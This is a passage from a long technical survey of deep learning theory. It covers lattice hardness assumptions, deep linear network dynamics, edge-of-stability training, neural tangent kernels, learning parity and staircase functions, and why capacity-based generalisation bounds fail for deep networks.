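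The lattice assumptions came closer to being broken. In November Anthropic announced a quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, slightly slower than polynomial. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The network results use unstructured lattices, so these findings leave their assumptions intact. The periodic-neuron result depends on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers, because its reduction turns a fast learner into a quantum algorithm for those problems.

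There is less evidence for local pseudorandom generators, because as of 7 October no result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* has a title about them.

### Why practice is easier than the worst case

Daniely, Frostig and Singer, in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call theoretical analyses of training "overly pessimistic", since in the worst case it is hard even to predict slightly better than chance with simple two-layer networks. Part of the gap between theory and practice comes from the theorems' strict requirements. Blum and Rivest, for example, fixed the network at three units and required a perfect fit. An engineer can enlarge a network that is too small, and with one hidden unit per training example some setting of the weights always fits. The engineer doesn't need the best setting either. A speaker on the 2015 podcast that Interconnects transcribed observed that successful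 aeroplanes and cars aren't the best possible ones.

Neither point is an answer to the cryptographic results, which rule out even modest success by learners of any polynomial size. Those results concern random inputs but worst-case targets, where the labelling network hides a secret much as a cipher does. Nobody chose the labels for photographs or sentences to hide the rule, and partial progress in learning them usually lowers the loss. But no one has yet stated a realistic condition that separates such targets from ciphers and can be used in a proof.

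Training is again guaranteed to succeed if the lower layers keep their random starting weights and only the last layer trains, because the loss is then convex. Daniely and colleagues prove that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate every function in a certain family of kernel functions. Researchers later extended convergence proofs to very wide networks in which all the layers train.

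### Deep linear networks

Removing σ gives a deep linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and mathematicians can solve its training exactly. Its loss is still non-convex, and its layers interact as they do in other deep networks. Simon and colleagues list it among the solvable cases that could play the role in deep learning that the harmonic oscillator plays in physics.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out its training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2014). Any target matrix splits into components, each of which connects one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output with some strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights are small and line up with these patterns, each component trains separately from the rest. For squared loss and very small learning steps, the amount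 a of the component that the network has learned changes at the rate

da/dt = 4a(s − a)

where t is the number of steps times η. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, and it stops when a reaches s. The time to get halfway is about log(s/a₀)/(4s), where a₀ is the starting value.

Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, the network starts with each at one millionth, and η = 0.01. The network has learned half of the stronger component after about 100 steps, when the weaker is still below a thousandth. The weaker one stays under a tenth of its final value for nearly 300 steps, then rises to nine tenths in little more than 100. The loss curve therefore has plateaus separated by sudden drops, although the training procedure doesn't change. In a 2019 paper on how children acquire concepts, the same three researchers used this to explain why learners separate plants from animals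 before they separate one bird from another. The broad distinction is the stronger component. A one-step linear model also learns strong components faster when the inputs are correlated in the right way, but it has no initial plateau.

For squared loss, deep linear networks have no bad local minima. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved this for two matrices in 1989, and Kenji Kawaguchi proved it for any number in 2016. In 2018, Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht extended the result to every differentiable convex loss, including cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. Their proof requires each hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that the result for squared loss does not extend to cross-entropy, which is true of Kawaguchi's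 theorem but not of Laurent and von Brecht's.

Huang and Deng's other, more serious caveat is that networks with three or more learned matrices can have saddles with no direction of downward curvature. For a product of three weights, the loss near the origin is about 1 − 2w₁w₂w₃, which is flat to second order. This flatness caused the 50,000 steps in the earlier table. Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that for a chain of single weights with standard random starting values, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with depth. The chain has no bad local minima at any depth, so their absence doesn't guarantee fast training.

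Widening a network can connect solutions that were separate. In the two-weight model, the solutions lie on two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and every path between them crosses a point where the loss is 1. With two hidden units, the slope is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If a and b both equal (cos θ, sin θ), turning θ through half a circle reverses the sign of every weight while the loss stays at zero. Huang and Deng cite Nguyen's proof that in sufficiently wide deep networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, all global minima belong to a single connected valley.

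Without that width, restoring σ means training can get stuck again. In f(x) = w₂ReLU(w₁x) with only positive inputs, a negative w₁ makes both the output and the gradient zero, and training never recovers. Larger networks can get stuck in less obvious ways. Safran and Shamir (2018) trained sums of ReLUs to match a target sum of the same kind on Gaussian inputs, and proved with a computer's help that bad local minima exist for 6 to 20 units. Gradient descent was much less likely to end in one when the trained network had a few more units than the target.

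### The edge of stability

Even without traps, gradient descent can fail by taking steps that are too large. On a parabola with curvature S, each step with learning rate η multiplies the signed distance to the minimum by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 18 gives a factor of −0.8, so the weight overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it. A curvature of 22 gives −1.2, so each step lands farther away than the last. Gradient descent diverges when S exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

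The curvature of a least-squares loss depends only on the data, so a user can compute it before training and choose η accordingly. In a deep network, the curvature also depends on the weights. At a solution of the two-weight problem, the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both solutions compute the same function. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first but not the second.

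In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the whole training set. Sharpness rose steadily until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss rose and fell from step to step but still decreased over longer stretches, even though the parabola calculation predicts that training should diverge at this point. Standard proofs that gradient descent converges require the sharpness to stay below 2/η so that the loss falls at every step, and these networks did not meet that condition for most of their training.

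Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee (2023) found why training doesn't blow up when sharpness passes 2/η. The weights start to bounce from side to side along the sharpest direction. To first order, the effects of the bouncing cancel on average, but a smaller term remains and pushes the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. The bouncing then dies down, sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats. A parabola lacks this correction because its curvature is the same everywhere.

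Cohen, Damian and colleagues turned this into a method of prediction in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025). They gave up on following each bounce and wrote an equation for the average path. With a single bouncing direction it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where t now counts steps, ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the variance of the bouncing. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. At the edge, σ² takes whatever value keeps the sharpness from rising further. The loss along this average path never increases, even while the actual loss jumps about. In experiments the equation closely tracked the long-run path of full-batch training for convolutional networks, transformers and other architectures, and versions of it worked for RMSProp,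 a method that adapts the step size for each weight.

This is the most detailed account of how realistic deep networks train, but it is a prediction rather than a guarantee. The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental. Using it means simulating the equation on the network, which takes more computation than training. Even a path on which the loss never rises can still end at a poor solution.

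It also leaves out the randomness of ordinary training. Gradients estimated from small batches make the weights fluctuate even where the loss surface curves gently, and sharpness then usually levels off below 2/η. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano (2024) found that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles near 2/η instead. Their finding locates the edge for stochastic training but does not give an equation for the average path. Huang and Deng explain that such an equation is hard to derive because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes as the weights move, so the weights need not settle into the kind of equilibrium that statistical physics handles best.

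## Very wide networks, frozen features and learned features

The strongest guarantee about training deep networks applies to networks so wide that they turn into one-step models. As the width goes to infinity, gradient descent provably drives the training loss to zero under mild conditions. Theorists can also calculate how well the trained network will do on new data, but in this limit the network no longer learns features.

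### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and it equals the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) of their features. Computing the kernel often takes much less computation than computing the features. For example, a small image might be a list of 3,072 numbers. Squaring the inner product of two such images takes only about 3,000 multiplications, and the result equals the inner product of two vectors of about 4.7 million features, one for each product of two pixel values. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features.

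Kernel ridge regression fits a one-step model by minimising the squared error on the training data plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The best w is always a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, because any part of w at right angles to all of them would make w longer without changing any training output. The trained model is therefore

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ), with c = (K + λI)⁻¹y

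where K is the n by n table of similarities between training examples, I is the identity matrix and y lists the labels. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) uses this recipe with a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. For the 50,000 training images, K has 2.5 billion entries. Training means solving one system of linear equations, so it cannot get stuck.

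Theorists can calculate the test error too. A kernel splits every target function into components, each with an eigenvalue μ that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. With n examples and no penalty, the model on average learns a fraction

qᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ)

of component i, where κ is whatever number makes the fractions add up to n. If vᵢ is the strength of component i in the target and the labels contain no noise, the expected squared test error is approximately

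Σ(1 − qᵢ)²vᵢ² / (1 − Σqᵢ²/n)

The derivation is approximate, but Simon and colleagues show that predictions of this kind match the measured test errors of linearised networks.

### The neural tangent kernel

To turn a deep network into a one-step model, expand its output to first order in the weights around their starting values w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the network's output, not of its loss. The right-hand side is linear in w, and its features are the entries of ∇f(x; w₀). Each weight in the network supplies one feature, which is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The corresponding kernel is

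Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave the kernel its name and proved that it stays constant during training as the network's width goes to infinity.

A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why. Let

f(x) = (1/√m)[a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)]

Its tangent kernel is the average, over the m units, of

σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′)(x·x′)

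where σ′ is the slope of σ. The starting weights are independent random numbers, so the average approaches a fixed value as m grows, whatever the random draw. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a version of this for shallow networks using the law of large numbers.

Training then barely changes the kernel. The factor 1/√m makes each unit's gradient about 1/√m in size, so its weights move about that far. With 10,000 units, each unit's weights move by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.0001. Together the units change the output by about 1, enough to fit the labels, although no single unit's feature has changed noticeably.

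For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues compute the kernel one layer at a time:

Θ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ + S⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾

S is the kernel that would result from training only the last layer. D is an average product of slopes of σ, and it scales the contribution of the layers below. Composition, which makes finite networks hard to analyse, becomes a simple recursion here.

With Θ fixed, the whole course of training has a formula. For squared loss and very small learning steps, the error along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt). It falls to 1% of its starting value by t = 4.6 if μ = 1, and by t = 460 if μ = 0.01. The loss is still non-convex in the original network's weights, but it is convex in the network's outputs, which in this limit follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ on the training set is positive, the training loss goes to zero.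 Jacot and colleagues proved that it is positive for distinct inputs of equal length and any σ that is not a polynomial.

Depth can weaken this guarantee. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence, and that training in this regime fails if adding layers makes the kernel singular (gives it a zero eigenvalue).

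No real network is infinitely wide, and early versions of the guarantee for finite networks required impractical widths. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent fits the training data with a two-layer ReLU network if the width is at least proportional to the sixth power of the number of examples. For 50,000 images, that is more than 10²⁸ units. Later proofs greatly reduced the required width.

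A more lasting objection is that the features never adapt to the data. A hidden layer that responds to random mixtures of pixels at the start of training still responds to nearly the same mixtures at the end. Researchers at first disagreed about how much this matters. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin said that a complete equivalence between networks and kernels would "change the whole game". In the same article, Chiyuan Zhang of Google doubted that the equivalence would hold for practical networks, whose weights can change dramatically. Some practical training may still come close to the equivalence. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is nearly linear in the weights.

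### How far fixed features get on photographs

The usual evidence that frozen features reduce accuracy comes from CIFAR-10. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the published test accuracies as of 2019 in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* A ResNet, a deep network in which connections skip over layers, reached 96%, while a tangent kernel reached 77% and a kernel built from random features reached 85%.

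Freezing features accounts for only part of the 19-point gap between the ResNet and the tangent kernel. The 77% comes from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019), which worked out the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network. A finite network with the same architecture, without extras such as batch normalisation, scored only about 6 points higher. So about two thirds of the gap came from the ResNet's better architecture and training methods.

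In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) later raised kernel accuracy to 91.2%, then a record for a pure kernel method, by enlarging the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. They also showed that a good architecture helps a lot even without feature learning. On the original training set, a Gaussian kernel gets about 40% of test images wrong, while a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network gets about 10% wrong. The convolutional kernel takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with less than a minute for the Gaussian one. For five million examples, the table K filled about 100 terabytes.

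The kernels did much worse on harder images. Adlam and colleagues report a best accuracy of 44.7% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Lazy and rich training

When a kernel and a separately designed network perform differently, it is unclear whether the features or some other difference is the cause. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, froze the features of an ordinary network by changing one number, a scale α. They subtracted the network's initial output, so that training began from an output of zero, and multiplied the result by α. They also divided the loss by α² to keep the size of the training steps comparable.

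The two-weight model shows the effect. Let f = α(w₁w₂ − 1), with both weights starting at 1 and a target output of 1. Both weights must grow to about 1.41 if α = 1, but only to 1.005 if α = 100. The gradient features, αw₂ and αw₁, therefore change by 41% when α = 1 and by 0.5% when α = 100, so a one-step model describes training almost perfectly at the larger α.

Chizat and colleagues proved that this happens for any smooth model. Over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance proportional to 1/α, and the difference between the model's outputs and those of its first-order expansion shrinks at the same rate. They called this lazy training. Training in which the features change substantially is now called rich.

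They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with α ranging from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped as α grew and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the share of ReLU units that were on for the same images before and after training approached 100%, a sign that the features had frozen. In a further experiment they widened two networks and trained each in both ways:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
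|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | Standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet | Lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks failed mainly because they did not fit even the training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the tangent kernel are so small that the error along the corresponding eigenvectors hardly shrinks in any practical training time. Arora and colleagues reached 77% with a better-designed lazy model, far above 57%. Chizat and colleagues' experiment is still strong evidence that successful networks are not lazy, because the same architectures gained about 30 points when their features could change.

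Infinitely wide networks can avoid lazy training if their output is scaled differently. With the factor 1/√m, the m units could together produce an output about √m times larger than a single unit's, so small changes to each unit's weights are enough to fit the labels. Dividing by m instead removes this surplus, so each unit's weights have to change substantially. Huang and Deng describe the resulting mean-field limit, which represents the network by the distribution of its units' weights. An equation describes how this distribution changes during training. The change depends on the distribution itself, because each unit's gradient depends on what the other units already compute. Later work extended the idea to networks of any depth, using a scaling rule that also lets engineers tune a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wider one.

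The guarantees for this limit are weaker than those for lazy training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that if training an infinitely wide two-layer network converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the initial units are varied enough. The theorem does not specify how many units are enough or how long training takes. Theorists had to make assumptions about the data to get those numbers.

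### Parity and the limits of a fixed kernel

Parity of k hidden bits is the standard test case. Each input is a list of d random bits, coded as +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, z₁z₂…zₖ, and the learner is not told which k.

No kernel chosen in advance can learn this from few examples. For a given set of n training inputs, every function the kernel machine can produce is a combination of the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). These span a space of at most n dimensions. There are d!/(k!(d − k)!) possible hidden sets, and the parities of any two are uncorrelated on random bits, so they point in directions at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions can contain only n such directions in total. On average, therefore, the kernel machine explains at most a fraction

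n × k!(d − k)!/d!

of the variation in the labels. With d = 100 and k = 4 there are 3,921,225 possible sets, so 100,000 examples explain at most 2.6%. For fixed k, the number of examples needed grows as dᵏ. The same argument applies to any one-step model if the number of features replaces n, so a large enough feature list and a large enough dataset are both necessary.

Gradient descent can change a network's features, but this helps only a little on parity. The gradient for the weight on a hidden bit comes from the correlation between the unit's response and the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. This correlation contains one starting weight for each of those bits, and each weight is about 1/√d in size, so the correlation is about (1/√d)ᵏ⁻¹. With d = 100 and k = 4, that is 0.001. An estimate from a single example has an error of about 1, and it takes a million examples to average that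 error down to 0.001.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) puts the number of steps at about dᵏ⁻¹, with one fresh example per step. A network that can learn features therefore saves roughly one factor of d over the best fixed kernel. This result assumes starting weights that treat all inputs alike. An engineer could choose weights that make gradient descent imitate another algorithm, including one that solves parity quickly, but nobody trains networks that way.

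### Staircases

Adding simpler terms to the label changes the outcome completely. Compare

z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The second function is called a staircase. A fixed kernel still needs about d⁴ examples to learn it, because learning the other terms doesn't make the last one easier to learn. A network trained by gradient descent needs only a number of examples proportional to d.

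The network learns one bit at a time. The term z₁ gives the weight on bit 1 a strong gradient from the start, so that weight grows. The gradient that z₁z₂ gives to the weight on bit 2 is proportional to the weight on bit 1, so it is weak at first and becomes strong once the network has learned bit 1. Learning bit 2 then strengthens the gradient for the weight on bit 3 in the same way. The multiplication of weights that makes the loss non-convex also lets the network build on what it has learned.

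In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) tested this with 30 bits, of which 10 mattered. They trained the same five-layer network with the same settings on both kinds of function. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the parity of the 10 bits. They also proved that a deep network can learn any staircase function in polynomial time. The proof assumes random input bits, quadratic units, sparse random connections and layer-by-layer training.

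*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a condition for ordinary two-layer networks to learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d. It must be possible to order the function's terms so that each adds at most one new bit. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets this condition, while z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ does not. The condition is necessary, and it is sufficient except for rare choices of coefficients. If the number of relevant bits grows slowly with d, the network still needs only polynomially many examples, whereas no one-step model can learn the function from polynomially many.

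Networks can still learn functions that break the condition. In the 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap as the largest number of new bits that any term brings in, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training takes about d steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and about d^(leap − 1) steps for larger leaps. In one experiment with 100 bits, the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly when the network found the next group of bits, and then stayed flat again, much as it does in deep linear networks. They proved the conjecture only for some functions of Gaussian inputs, with a two-layer network and a modified form of gradient descent that uses each example only once.

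These theorems make precise Sutskever's guess that training learns easy correlations first and builds on them to learn harder ones. They also show that, for this to work, the easy correlations must involve the same variables as the hard ones. Whether photographs and text have this structure is an empirical question.

### Targets with several levels

A staircase is still one list of terms in the raw input. In a fuller hierarchy, later features are functions of earlier ones. Allen-Zhu and Li studied targets of the form

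H(x) = F(x) + βG(F(x))

where F is a simple function, G is a more complicated one applied to F's output, and β is small. A model that learned only F would have a squared error of about β². They proved that gradient descent on a three-layer ResNet brings the error down to about β⁴, or from 0.01 to 0.0001 if β = 0.1. When F consists of two linear functions of d inputs and G is a polynomial of degree 10, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d. Earlier guarantees needed about d¹⁰, because they treated G(F(x)) as an arbitrary polynomial of degree 10 in the raw inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that for some simple input distributions no kernel method gets below about β² with a comparable number of examples.

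The positive result holds for every distribution of inputs, which is rare in this field, but it requires a strong assumption about the labels. Their simple part has to dominate so that the first layer can learn it before the complicated part becomes useful. Both layers must also train together, because the first layer trained alone would keep an error of about β that the second could not correct. In a follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that with enough examples the upper layers help correct the lower ones, which removes the β⁴ floor and allows more layers. According to the 2021 staircase paper, however, the follow-up covers networks with quadratic units and a depth of at most log log n for n inputs, which is only about four for a million inputs.

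Other proofs drop the requirement that the simple part appear separately in the label but assume Gaussian inputs. In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee proved that a three-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a quadratic function of d inputs and g is a function of one number. The network learns p as a feature and then fits g to it. Later work by Zihao Wang, Nichani and Lee reduced the number of examples to about d², the best possible, since a quadratic has about d²/2 coefficients. If g has degree q, a kernel method needs about d^(2q) examples. For d = 100 and q = 3, that is a trillion examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

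In 2025 Yatin Dandi and colleagues extended this kind of analysis in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*. Their target functions depend on the input through successively smaller sets of features. They proved that gradient descent can find these sets in order, so that each layer makes the problem easier for the next. The proof again assumes Gaussian inputs, and it uses a controlled form of training that differs from ordinary practice.

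Gaussian vectors have little in common with sentences or images, in which small parts form larger ones. The random hierarchy model, introduced by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, is closer. Each class label expands into a short string of high-level symbols, chosen at random from m equivalent strings. Each of those symbols expands in the same way, and so on for L levels. With 8 classes, m = 8, strings of length 2 and three levels, each input has 8 symbols, and there are about 17 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need roughly

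(number of classes) × mᴸ

examples, about 4,000 in this case. Shallow networks need a number that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The explanation for the formula is that strings that stand for the same symbol have the same correlation with the class label, so a network can group them once it has seen enough examples to measure that correlation. The grouped strings then serve as the features for the next level. Cagnetta and colleagues supported this explanation with a calculation and experiments, but not a complete proof. The explanation depends on the random rules leaving some correlation between low-level strings and labels. Rules that worked like parity would leave none, so the grouping could not start.

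### Supervising the intermediate steps

When the lower levels can't be inferred from the labels, a teacher can supply the intermediate results. Suppose the task is to find the parity of 32 hidden bits among 100. There are about 10²⁶ possible sets of 32 bits, far too many to search. But the parity can be computed in 31 steps by multiplying two values at a time. If the training data include the correct result of every step, the learner has to identify which two available values were multiplied at each one. These are 31 separate problems, each with fewer than 10,000 possible answers.

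Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that this makes parity learnable for a recurrent network trained by gradient descent, even when half the bits are relevant. Their theorem applies to every task that breaks down into polynomially many simple steps, each depending on a fixed number of earlier results. By the argument of Poggio and colleagues, that includes every function a computer can evaluate efficiently, including ciphers. The theorem doesn't contradict the cryptographic hardness results, because someone who saw every intermediate value of an encryption could work out the key.

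*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate results. The model can learn parity in a single gradient update if training scores every intermediate parity and supplies the correct earlier results at each step. Without intermediate supervision, gradient methods of limited precision need a very large number of updates. The inputs are uniformly random bits in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the intermediate steps.

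Easier examples can sometimes replace labelled steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Zixuan Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model must apply k hidden permutations in sequence, interleaved with k permutations given in the input. A statistical-query algorithm that makes polynomially many queries needs a number of examples exponential in k if it sees only hard examples. If the training data also include the same task with fewer permutations, gradient descent on a transformer with about log k layers learns it in polynomial time. The short examples act like the lower steps in a staircase. The theorem requires them to use the same hidden permutations as the long ones. Someone designing a dataset can ensure this, but ordinary text may not meet the condition.

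### Theorems about features after training

All these proofs follow training from start to finish, which is why they need such specific data. Another approach starts from a trained network and asks what must be true of its features. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) assumes that training included weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on the size of the weights, and stopped where the gradient is zero. If a layer with weights W receives the vector hᵢ from the layer below on example i, then

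WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The left-hand side shows which directions in its input the layer amplifies. The proof takes the condition that the gradient is zero and multiplies it by Wᵀ, and it makes no assumption about the data. In return, it cannot say whether training reaches such a point or whether the features found there are any good.

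Similar formulas have led to kernel machines that learn features. A recursive feature machine applies a standard kernel to Wx instead of the input x, where W is a learned matrix. It fits the kernel model, measures which input directions most affect the model's output, updates W to emphasise them, and repeats. Each fit is still a convex problem, but the loop as a whole doesn't have the guarantees that convexity gives each fit.

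So far, the gains have been shown mostly on simple data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that on small images of handwritten characters and clothing, these kernel machines can be more accurate than fully connected networks and are almost always more robust to deliberate changes in the input. However, learning features instead of using a fixed kernel often raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robustness.

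A 2026 theorem uses the features of a trained network to limit its generalisation gap. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, take the gradient features at the trained weights, where tangent-kernel theory takes them at the starting weights. From these they compute an effective dimension D, which for a one-step model is

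D = Σ(μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²

where the μⱼ are now the eigenvalues of the features' covariance on the training data and λ is the strength of the weight penalty. A direction counts as nearly 1 if μⱼ is much larger than λ and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so D is roughly the number of directions that the model uses. For a deep network, the formula also includes the curvature of the loss. The expected gap is then at most of order √(D/n), however many weights the network has.

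The inputs can come from anywhere, but the theorem treats them as fixed, so it covers new noisy labels for the same inputs but not new inputs. The noise must have a bell-shaped or similar distribution, and training must end at a local minimum that shifts smoothly when a label changes. Kharel and colleagues found in experiments that training often compresses the features, which makes D smaller. No theorem yet shows that gradient descent does this on realistic data.

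## Generalisation bounds based on capacity, and why they fail for deep networks

Proving that training succeeds does not bound the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test error. Classical learning theory bounds this gap by limiting capacity, the range of functions that a model family can represent. If every function in the family has a small gap, so does the function that training picks. This reasoning, known as uniform convergence, gives useful guarantees for many one-step models. For deep networks it mostly gives vacuous bounds, only partly because of depth.

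### Counting functions

The training error of a function fixed in advance is an average over n independent examples, like an opinion poll. It misses the test error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). A trained function needs a different argument, because training chose it for doing well on these very examples. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them misses by more than ε is at most N times as large. With 99% confidence, every gap is therefore at most

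√((log N + log 200)/(2n))

For a billion functions and 10,000 examples, this is 3.6 percentage points.

Real-valued weights give infinitely many functions, but many of them label the data identically. The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it equals the number of features, p. If such a classifier makes no training errors, then with 99% confidence

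test error ≤ (2/n)[p log₂(2en/p) + log₂ 200]

With 20 features and 100,000 examples, the limit is 0.6% for any data distribution and training method. With 270,000 features and 1.2 million images, as in Oxford's ImageNet entry, the formula gives a limit above 200%, which is vacuous.

Limiting the size of the weights can rescue the guarantee. Suppose feature vectors have norm (length) at most R and weight vectors have norm at most B. Capacity can then be the average success of the best function in the family at matching labels chosen by coin flips, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. The best w points along the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its random sign. The signs mostly cancel, so this sum has a typical length of at most R√n, and the Rademacher complexity is at most

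RB/√n

The margin on an example is y w·φ(x). With 99% confidence, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below 1, plus 2RB/√n, plus a small term that allows for an unrepresentative training sample. If R = 1, B = 10, n is a million and every margin is at least 1, the bound is about 2.2%. Like the perceptron's mistake bound, this one does not depend on the number of features.

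Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out that what explains an SVM's success depends on the setting. When examples far outnumber features, the VC bound is enough to explain it. If the classifier performs equally well as the number of features grows, only the margin can explain this.

### The product over layers

A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In a deep network, each layer can stretch what the previous one has already stretched, so the factors multiply. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, summarise two leading bounds, one of them by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Telgarsky. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both have the form

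gap ≤ (RL√h/(γ√n)) × ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖…‖W_L‖ × distance

for L layers of width h and margin γ, where the last factor measures how far training moved the weights. A spectral norm of 2 per layer contributes about 1,000 at 10 layers and 10¹⁵ at 50. Because the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, offsetting these factors would take a million times as many examples at 10 layers and 10³⁰ times as many at 50.

Each copy of the tent map has slope 2, so the sawtooth made by composing ten copies has slope 1,024. A bound on how sharply any network with these norms can vary has to allow for that sawtooth, so the product of norms is not just a flaw in the proofs.

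A large product of layer norms would not weaken the bound if the margin grew in proportion, but trained networks rarely stretch real inputs by the maximum at every layer. If each layer's norm is 2 and real inputs grow by a factor of 1.2 per layer, the product overstates the stretching by a factor of about 165 at 10 layers and 10¹¹ at 50. In a bound for a one-step model, this kind of error occurs only once.

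Bounds based on the number of weights also fail. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, and for the Toronto network this product is about 400 times the number of training images. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds for deep networks as generally vacuous, and notes that some cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants.

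### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that better constants would not make bounds of this general kind useful. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The results below are for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

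| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
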